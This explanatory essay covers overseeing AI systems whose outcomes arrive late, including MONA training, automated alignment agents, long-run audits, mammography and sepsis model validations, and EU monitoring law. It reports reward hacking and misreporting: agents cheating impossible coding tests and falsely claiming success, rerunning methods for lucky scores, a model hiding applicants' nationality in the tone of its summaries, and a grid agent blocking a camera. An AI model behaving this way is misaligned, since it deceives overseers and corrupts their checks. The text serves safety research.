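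Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how many errors reviewers miss. Their evidence from current systems shows that errors are common. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But they say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so their conclusion depends on errors becoming harder to catch as tasks get harder.

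In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful about part of the work. He thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He worries more about conceptual questions, which people can check only by thinking about them, as in philosophy. He hopes that automating the experimental work would help with the rest. He and AISI differ mainly over how much fuzzy judgement ordinary experiments involve.

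### Automated researchers on measurable failures

Experiments have started to test the easier part of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme that assigned AI agents to fix ten known faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The researchers chose these faults because public benchmarks already measure them.

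For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

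The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that achieved 60%, 60% and 0% would score zero. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in audits where another AI model invented new situations to provoke the fault. Chen and colleagues found that agents optimising a single benchmark got results that did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of measures was important. The faults did not disappear. In sycophancy runs that compared set-ups, the standard one achieved 23% to 29% of the possible improvement.

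Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults the humans worked on. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so part of the agents' lead is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

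Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' work afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these reruns reached the top three. A lucky rerun can score as well as a real improvement, but the agent's written reasoning showed the difference. However, an agent trained to avoid detection might not write down its reasons.

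The project tests only whether AI agents can do useful alignment work when every attempt gets quick, safe and reasonably direct feedback. Chen and colleagues accept that it doesn't cover the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Benchmarks measured whether a fix worked, so the agents relied mainly on outcome-based feedback. Someone still had to choose the benchmarks and decide that they measure what matters, which is one of the fuzzy judgements.

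The checks are also somewhat correlated, because language models graded some of the benchmarks, and Claude models proposed the methods, screened the code, and ran and judged the audits. If these models share a blind spot, every one of those checks could miss the same problem. Benchmarks graded by fixed rules give some protection against this.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It reached a score of 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which one model aligns a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 chose among more than 50 attempts by their scores on these audits, so the 65% partly reflects how well it had learned to pass them.

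Chen and colleagues list failures that have no benchmark yet as a limit on the method, because the agents would have nothing to optimise. They also expect some faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so an agent would need days to find out whether a fix had worked. If each test took three days, five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods. Research on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, could continue in the meantime.

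## Training for immediate approval only

Checking every step of a model's work doesn't stop it from learning long plans, because ordinary reinforcement learning still gives early steps credit for rewards that arrive later. Training on distant results reinforces any sequence of steps that ends in a good recorded result, including sequences that corrupt the record. Developers may therefore have a reason to ignore long-run outcomes even when they could use them.

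Suppose the bank's AI system manages loans after approval and earns a reward for each loan marked as repaid. In month 30 it offers a struggling borrower a larger loan, which the borrower uses to pay off the old one. An officer checking the records would see ordinary refinancing in the offer and a repaid loan in the old file. The new loan only postpones a likely default, but training would make such offers more common.

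Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it multi-step when at least two of its steps are necessary for the reward. They expect multi-step hacking to be harder to catch than a single bad action, partly because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice a hack, which doesn't help with hacks they miss.

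### Incentives to change one's own users

A news recommender that is rewarded for predicting clicks can increase its reward by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with varied tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning algorithm will find the second method. The obvious defence is myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its immediate reward. Changing users raises the reward only later, so myopic training should give the learner no incentive to do it.

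Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. In each round an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation therefore represents any sacrifice that improves the agent's later conditions, and a myopic learner should always defect.

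Simple myopic learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from the good conditions they had created, so their copies spread. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, although the rule that trained each one still ignored later rounds.

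Even without this selection, a myopic Q-learning algorithm failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The algorithm estimates the average reward of each choice and usually repeats its last choice. It therefore mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5, so the two choices looked about equally good.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of any sacrifice. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

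Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service where showing users a topic increased their interest in it and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the recommenders' accuracy faster, but it also changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests further. The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how large these effects are in real services, but it does show that selecting among models can strengthen them. Only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy caused extra change.

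Companies often select models for their long-run effects on users by hand. For example, a company might reward each chatbot reply separately but release whichever version has the most returning users after six months. A developer who wants training to favor only immediate results therefore has to choose between finished models by their immediate results too.

### Rewarding each step alone

A purely myopic system may be of little use, since most worthwhile tasks take more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, get the foresight from an overseer instead. They call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose the action $a$ that maximises

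$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

which is the reward now plus the discounted rewards for the rest of the task. MONA trains it to maximise

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Under this rule, the bank's refinancing offer earns whatever an officer thinks of it that day, and the old loan's repayment adds nothing.

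MONA can in principle learn a policy better than the overseer's own. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r^A$ is the value of letting an expert finish the task, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert, because it always picks the best next step given how the expert would continue. If $r^A$ is the value of letting the best possible policy finish, MONA learns that policy. Both proofs assume the overseer's estimates are exact.

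In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah base the case for the method on two assumptions. They assume that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long sequence, and that a hack that fits into one step is usually less dangerous than one that needs several. Both assumptions depend on the size of a step, so a developer has to make each step too small to do unacceptable damage.

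### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier ones.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code earned up to 1 for the share of tests it passed, and the tests earned up to 0.1. For example, thorough tests that the code passes 70% of the time would earn a total of 0.8, while trivial tests that it always passes would earn 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.1, so training does not favour the trivial ones.

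After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on the researchers' hidden tests. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones, so its lower score here did not mean its code was worse. The MONA agent did sometimes write code that listed the expected answer to each test, a hack that can be done in a single step.

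The second task uses synthetic loan applications. The researchers fixed the correct decision on each in advance, so the task has no three-year wait and no unknown repayments. The same Gemini model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality, as the researchers wanted, could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

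The ordinary agent scored well above the MONA agent, and its average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 because it had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. A Welsh applicant whose data called for acceptance got a favourable summary, while an English applicant with identical finances got a doubtful one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each file, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 whatever the nationality, so it missed out on reward that the researchers didn't want it to earn.

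In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to discuss nationality openly. So a model may conceal its reasons even if nobody has punished it for stating them.

The third task was a small grid on which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, and the researchers wanted the agent to push in only one. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push in both. MONA taught it to push in one box and stop, for half the reward. When the researchers applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera, it stopped doing so. An agent that had never tried blocking the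 camera would also have looked safe, so this result shows that MONA changes what training rewards.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce a hack. The researchers also built an auction in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win cheaply. The agents tried various ways of cooperating, including coded bids, but never settled on one, so the results for MONA were inconclusive. The researchers chose or adjusted the other tasks to make hacking likely, and nobody yet knows how MONA compares with ordinary training on typical tasks.

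### What the overseer may look at

The overseer must not base approval on what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What training can still reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Only steps the overseer could build on |
| The overseer judges the step, assuming the AI will continue | Steps whose value the overseer can see, or thinks they can |
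| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Steps that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | Steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| A simulation in which the AI finishes the task | Any plan that works in the simulator |
| The real outcome | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

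One test on the loan applications used a simulated continuation. An untrained copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. Reward hacking returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the untrained copy. This suggests a risk in hindsight simulation, which Liang and colleagues use to stop shopping advisers from flattering customers. Showing raters a simulated outcome helps against bad advice in a single reply, but in a longer task it can reward a plan that the raters would have rejected if they had understood it.

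For the same reason, the bank can't safely use an accurate forecaster of defaults as the overseer. If traders in a prediction market noticed that a summary's tone revealed nationality, they would bet that the decision would be correct, so the summary would earn high approval even though nobody at the bank knew why.

Training for immediate approval also works less well when the approval reflects poor foresight. On the grid, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead training could look. With larger errors, training had to look further ahead for the agent to complete the task at all, but if it looked too far ahead, the agent learned to block the camera. They could always find a number of steps that avoided both problems, but only because they knew how many steps the hack took. With very large errors, the agent blocked the camera more often than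 it did with no approval at all.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied imperfect overseers on the same grid. From results Google DeepMind had released, he found that the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. He then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval, using one simple program to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

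That result provides little evidence about learned overseers. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. He ran most settings only once. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring back the hacking.

### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Two years before MONA, Steven Byrnes analysed a very similar proposal. He doubts that anyone knows how to make agents trained on real-world experience safe. In the version he considered, an AI system thinks privately for as long as it needs and then proposes a step. An auditor sometimes judges the proposal without carrying it out, and training uses only that judgement. When Byrnes asked Farquhar and colleagues whether MONA was the same idea, one of them said it was and traced the idea to Paul Christiano.

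Byrnes agrees that this solves a narrow problem. If an AI system gained money or influence, training wouldn't reinforce the actions that brought them. Training would still reward proposals that look better than they are, and he expects their explanations to become more elaborate and eventually manipulative. He thinks this is much less dangerous than rewarding an AI system for getting auditors to help it escape.

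His larger objection is that training only on approval would make AI systems less capable. He gives the example of a system designing an aeroplane that proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the whole design can't distinguish it from a thousand similar ones. Suppose only one of the thousand advances the project, and the auditor wrongly approves 1% of the rest. About ten useless questions then get the same reward as the useful one, so the training doesn't teach the system to pick the useful one. To do better, the auditor would have to redo much of the project.

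He thinks the problem is worst for steps meant to gather information, because their value depends on half-formed ideas that the auditor doesn't share. Training for immediate approval also rules out good actions that people can't understand beforehand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and fix.

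In the discussion of the blog post, a reader worried that the training would produce actions that merely look good to the judges. One of the paper's authors replied that an inattentive overseer of a restaurant-booking agent might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking page, so the agent would be slow but still useful. The author also recommended showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action. Another contributor suggested having copies of the model argue over each step in front of a human judge, who would mark down any leap they couldn't follow.

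These answers are good for restaurant bookings, where anyone can spot a wrong click, but weaker for the aeroplane, where the system knows far more about the project than the person judging it. MONA helps most where judging a step is much easier than thinking of it. The disagreement is largely about how much valuable work is like that, which nobody has measured. Readers asked for tests on tasks that the researchers hadn't picked for being easy to hack, and the researchers replied that they would like to see such tests but had moved on to other work. Byrnes also said that his objections might have good answers he hadn't found.

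In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes still ruled out MONA, mainly because it would make AI less capable. One commenter replied that even ordinary training rewards an agent only for what happens within a limited period, and that this period was then too short for a secret bid for power to earn reward. Another commenter expected the period to lengthen as AI companies make progress. If it does, MONA will be more useful, because it will remove a larger incentive for such bids.

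Byrnes also worries that an AI system may develop preferences about the future, since it has to predict the future to predict what auditors will approve. Those preferences would help it in normal audits and cause trouble only in unfamiliar circumstances, perhaps too late to correct. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a similar worry from the researcher Richard Ngo, that a capable agent might choose a single step that commits its later steps to some goal of its own, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

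### What approval offers for each kind of missing outcome

Approval lets the bank train today on loans that won't finish until 2029, but it doesn't show how those loans will finish. If officers believe that payment holidays cost the bank money, when in fact they prevent enough defaults to pay for themselves, the system will learn to refuse them and keep refusing until the officers change their minds. Officers can learn from old loans, but the more directly they base their approval on the system's own results, the closer the bank comes to ordinary training on outcomes.

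A loan officer can judge any proposed action, including a loan that the bank will never make, so approval covers actions not taken more evenly than real results do. But the officer's judgement adds no evidence about what would have happened. If officers underrate applicants with short credit histories, the system will learn to underrate them too.

MONA is most useful when a result is unsafe to bring about. If an AI system proposes copying itself to another company's computers, an overseer can reject the step without first seeing what it leads to. This works only if the overseer recognises the danger from the proposal, but a dangerous plan may consist of steps that each look harmless. MONA would not reward the plan's success, but it would still reward each step the overseer approved.

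MONA removes one cause of diffuse harm. A chatbot trained with MONA gets no reward for making a user more dependent on it over six months, so training does not optimize for dependence. Dependence could still develop by accident, and an overseer reading single replies would not notice that users were spending a minute less each week with their friends.

The protection is even weaker if the overseer is the user. According to the follow-up post, ordinary training on human ratings is already much like MONA, because people rate one reply at a time. Farquhar and colleagues list sycophancy among the faults that MONA can't fix, since a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step. Discouraging flattery would require approval from someone who knows, from long-run studies, how it affects people over months.

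## Checking outcomes years later

Overseers can learn how flattery affects people over months only if somebody goes back and checks. A long-run audit does this by comparing a sample of past outputs with what happened afterward. It is slow, but it shows whether a surrogate, forecast or simulated consequence matched the eventual outcome.

Suppose a bank's chatbot advises customers on whether to combine their debts into one loan, and the bank wants to know how many were better off three years later. Its own files show who repaid, but not who borrowed elsewhere to do it. To find that out, someone has to interview each customer and go through their accounts, which the bank can afford to do for 500 customers but not for 100,000.

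### The steps of an audit

The audit begins on the day the chatbot gives the advice, when the bank saves the conversation, what it knew about the customer, the model's version, the model's forecast of whether the advice will work, and the probability with which the chatbot recommended combining the debts. Reconstructing any of this later is unreliable. For example, if the bank asks a newer model in 2029 for a forecast about a 2026 customer, that model's training data may already include what interest rates did in between. The bank needs the version to tell which model made a mistake, and the probability to reweight the results when evaluating a successor that would give different advice. It also can't trust the log if the chatbot can edit it.

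The bank also has to write down in advance what counts as success. "Better off" could mean lower monthly payments, less total debt or fewer missed bills, and a bank that chooses afterwards can pick the measure that makes the chatbot look best.

Next the bank draws a random sample. Checking only customers who complained would turn up mostly failures, while checking only those who came back for another loan would turn up mostly successes. The staff shouldn't know who is in the sample, because they might give those customers extra help. The bank can still sample some kinds of case more heavily than others. For example, it could audit one in 20 unusual cases and one in 250 ordinary ones, then count each audited unusual case 20 times and each ordinary one 250 times.

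While the bank waits, it loses touch with some customers. Suppose it can't reach 150 of the 500, and 250 of the other 350 are better off. The success rate among those it reached is 71%, but the rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 50%, if the advice failed everyone missing, to 80%, if it helped them all. Unless the bank stays in contact with customers during the three years, it may learn very little from the audit.

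After the three years, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts finds out what happened to each customer, because an interviewer who knows that the model gave a customer a 95% chance may settle a doubtful case in the model's favour.

Finally, the bank compares the results with the forecasts and makes changes, since the audit alone only records past mistakes. It can train the chatbot's successor on the audited cases. If raters gave high marks to advice that later failed, it can retrain the reward model to score such advice lower. It can also change the rules of use the same day, for instance by sending some customers to a human adviser.

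### Combining a small audit with many forecasts

The bank now has 500 checked results and 100,000 unchecked forecasts. The forecasts may be biased and the checked results are few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Let $f(X)$ be the model's forecast for a case and $Y$ the real result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $N$ unchecked cases, marked with a tilde, and $n$ audited ones, the estimated success rate is

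$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the average forecast over all the unchecked cases. The second, called the rectifier, is how much too high the forecasts were, on average, in the audited cases.

Suppose the model forecasts an average success rate of 82% over the 100,000 cases. For the 500 audited cases, it forecast 80%, but 71% succeeded. Those forecasts were nine points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the cases is 73%. This is higher than the 71% in the audit because the model forecast a slightly lower success rate for the audited customers than for the rest.

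The squared standard error of the estimate is

$$SE^2 = \frac{s_e^2}{n}+\frac{s_f^2}{N}$$

where $s_e$ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors and $s_f$ that of the forecasts. The 95% confidence interval that Angelopoulos and colleagues give runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. With 100,000 forecasts the second fraction is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 audited cases. The width therefore depends on how well the model tells successes from failures. The table gives the margin for four invented cases.

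| Forecasts | Standard deviation of the errors | Margin with 500 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.20 | ±1.8 points |
| Fairly good | 0.38 | ±3.3 points |
| Not used, audit alone | none | ±4.0 points |
| Yes or no at random, 80% yes | 0.61 | ±5.3 points |

With fairly good forecasts, the true success rate is probably between 70% and 76%. That is about as precise as auditing 710 customers without forecasts, a useful but modest saving. With the original method, bad forecasts make the estimate less precise than the audit alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. *PPI++* corrects this by relying on the forecasts only as much as their quality justifies, so it would in effect ignore those in the last row.

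The interval is valid even if the forecaster is bad, so the method is useful for models that nobody fully understands. But the audited and unchecked cases must come from the same population, so a biased sample invalidates the interval. The forecaster also must not have been trained on the audited cases. If the bank trains its next forecaster on these 500 results, it needs new results to check that forecaster.

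An average can hide where the errors are. Suppose half of the 500 customers are salaried and half are self-employed. The model forecast 90% success for the first group and 70% for the second, and the real rates were 90% and 52%. The whole nine-point error comes from the self-employed, so the bank should change only what the chatbot tells them. With 250 people in that group, the 52% has a margin of error of about six points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. But if the bank split the sample into ten groups of 50, each margin would be about 14 points, and the bank would start mistaking chance differences for real ones.

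### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has the best examples of these checks because researchers there often plan to wait years for a result. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI support for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored each one from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

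The first results were for cancers found at screening. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis, in which the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, 29% higher with AI, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

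The number of cancers found is a surrogate for the benefit of screening, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those only leads to unnecessary treatment. A better test is whether fewer women develop interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Measuring this takes years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, about three years after the last of 105,934 women joined the trial.

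| Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, interim analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found at screening, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, meaning that AI support is no more than 20% worse than standard reading. The trial met this standard because 1.18 is below 1.20. The result is useful given how much reading the system saves, but it doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers, because the data are also consistent with a rate 18% higher.

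At these rates, the AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the standard group about 93. By Lehr's rule of thumb, reliably detecting this difference would take about 600,000 women per group, eleven times as many as the trial had in each. Detecting the difference in cancers found at screening takes only about 46,000 per group. One trial could therefore settle the short-run question but only partly answer the long-run one.

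The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so the drop in interval cancers was about 15% of the increase in detections. The ASCO Post gives a range for that drop from 0.28 more interval cancers to 0.70 fewer, so even at the favourable end it equals only half of the extra detections. The rest may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, in which case finding them early could still help, but some may never have caused harm. The position paper argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

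Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. But this measure, called sensitivity, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it would rise even if every extra cancer found were harmless. More encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the worrying kinds, such as 38 larger tumours compared with 48. These counts are small, and the researchers present them only as description. Finding out how many deaths AI support prevents, if any, will require a much later check.

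### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

MASAI's researchers planned their check before the screening began, whereas outside researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model after hundreds of hospitals had already installed it. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with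 sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic disputed the findings, partly over what to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. Each side had a defensible number, but for a different outcome. The bank avoids this problem by defining success before it checks the results.

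Michigan's result was close to the average across studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies covering 922,754 cases and got 0.65. But results varied so widely that a hospital couldn't learn much about its own patients from another hospital's audit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evaluations ranging from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

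Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built with a different statistical method and adjustable to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it did better at every site. It still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch one case in the 12 hours before it began, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts.

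The new version is much better, and outside criticism probably helped, though the study doesn't show that it caused the improvement. According to Epic, as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations running 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Wong and colleagues describe a weakness in their own check that would affect almost any audit of a system in use. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis doctors missed, and who therefore got neither, counted as not having it. If the model missed that patient too, the study counted its prediction as correct.

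Second, the alarm may help produce the outcome it predicts. An alert can lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and for a patient with failing organs, those orders are enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The researchers think this could have made the model look more accurate than it is. They found no significant change in the share of patients with sepsis after the new version was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the effect may be small. Running both versions silently would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

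The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. A model can predict sepsis well without improving outcomes if doctors have already noticed the sepsis or are too tired of false alarms to respond.

### Legal duties to monitor after release

Epic's customers learned how the model performed largely because academics chose to study it. The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring high-risk systems a duty of the provider, roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those that judge people's creditworthiness (Annex III) and AI in many medical devices (Annex I).

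The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The law's stated reason is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

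Article 72 isn't on the list of postponed rules, so on paper the duty to monitor has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, reads it that way for AI in products covered by the first part of Annex I. But it is hard to see what the duty requires before the later dates, because the monitoring is supposed to check requirements that don't apply yet, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are also postponed.

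Each provider must base its monitoring on a written plan. The European Commission was going to impose a standard template, but the amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation, but two providers of similar systems may then measure different things, as Epic and its critics did.

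The high-risk rules cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank's lending system went into service in March 2026 and the bank never significantly changes its design, Article 72 won't require anyone to check how its loans turned out. The exemption also gives companies a small reason not to change an old system when an audit suggests they should.

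Even where Article 72 applies, it doesn't require a long-run audit, a random sample, a waiting period or a record of the system's probabilities. The Act requires a system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, a sixth of the life of a three-year loan. The monitoring duty also falls on the provider, while the customer often has the outcome data. A company that sells credit scores to banks doesn't see repayments unless the banks share their files. Incident reports will cover a death or a serious injury, but nobody would file one because a chatbot's advice works 73% of the time instead of 82%.

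A provider could still meet the duty with a good audit, and the law gives it a reason to pay for one. Whether providers do that or only count complaints will depend a lot on the Commission's guidance, which doesn't exist yet.

### Where audits fall short

An audit can check only outcomes that occurred and left a record. If the chatbot told 40,000 customers not to combine their debts, the bank can find out how they fared but not how they would have fared with the loan, unless it assigned some of the advice at random. Interviews with 500 customers also don't reveal diffuse effects, such as those on the town's shops. Measuring those effects requires a comparison group kept separate from the start, like the one Facebook kept for two years.

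The audit can also miss rare harms. If none of the 500 audited customers lost their home because of the advice, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 of the 100,000 customers. The bank can improve its chances of finding these harms by auditing more of the cases that look dangerous, but only if it already has some idea of how to recognize them.

Late results may also describe a model that is no longer in use. The bank will probably have replaced its 2026 chatbot by the time it knows how the 2026 advice worked out. The nine-point correction applies to that chatbot's forecasts about 2026 customers, so using it in 2029 assumes that the new model makes the same mistakes. The AI system in the MASAI trial has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with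 version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. It appears to be better at spotting cancers that screening already catches, but no better at spotting those it misses. It probably keeps the benefits found in the trial, but no trial has followed women screened with it for the years needed to confirm that.

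With off-policy evaluation, the bank can use the 500 audited results to estimate how well the new chatbot would have done, as long as its advice isn't too different from the old chatbot's. Some findings also remain useful after the model is replaced. If raters overvalued confident advice to the self-employed in 2026, raters in 2029 may well do the same, and the bank can correct the instructions it gives them.

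Some harm happens before an audit can detect it. The bank can limit the damage by letting the chatbot advise only 1,000 customers until the first results arrive, but then everyone else waits three years for advice that may be good, and competitors may not wait. A cap also works only if each output can do limited harm, which rules it out for a superintelligent system.
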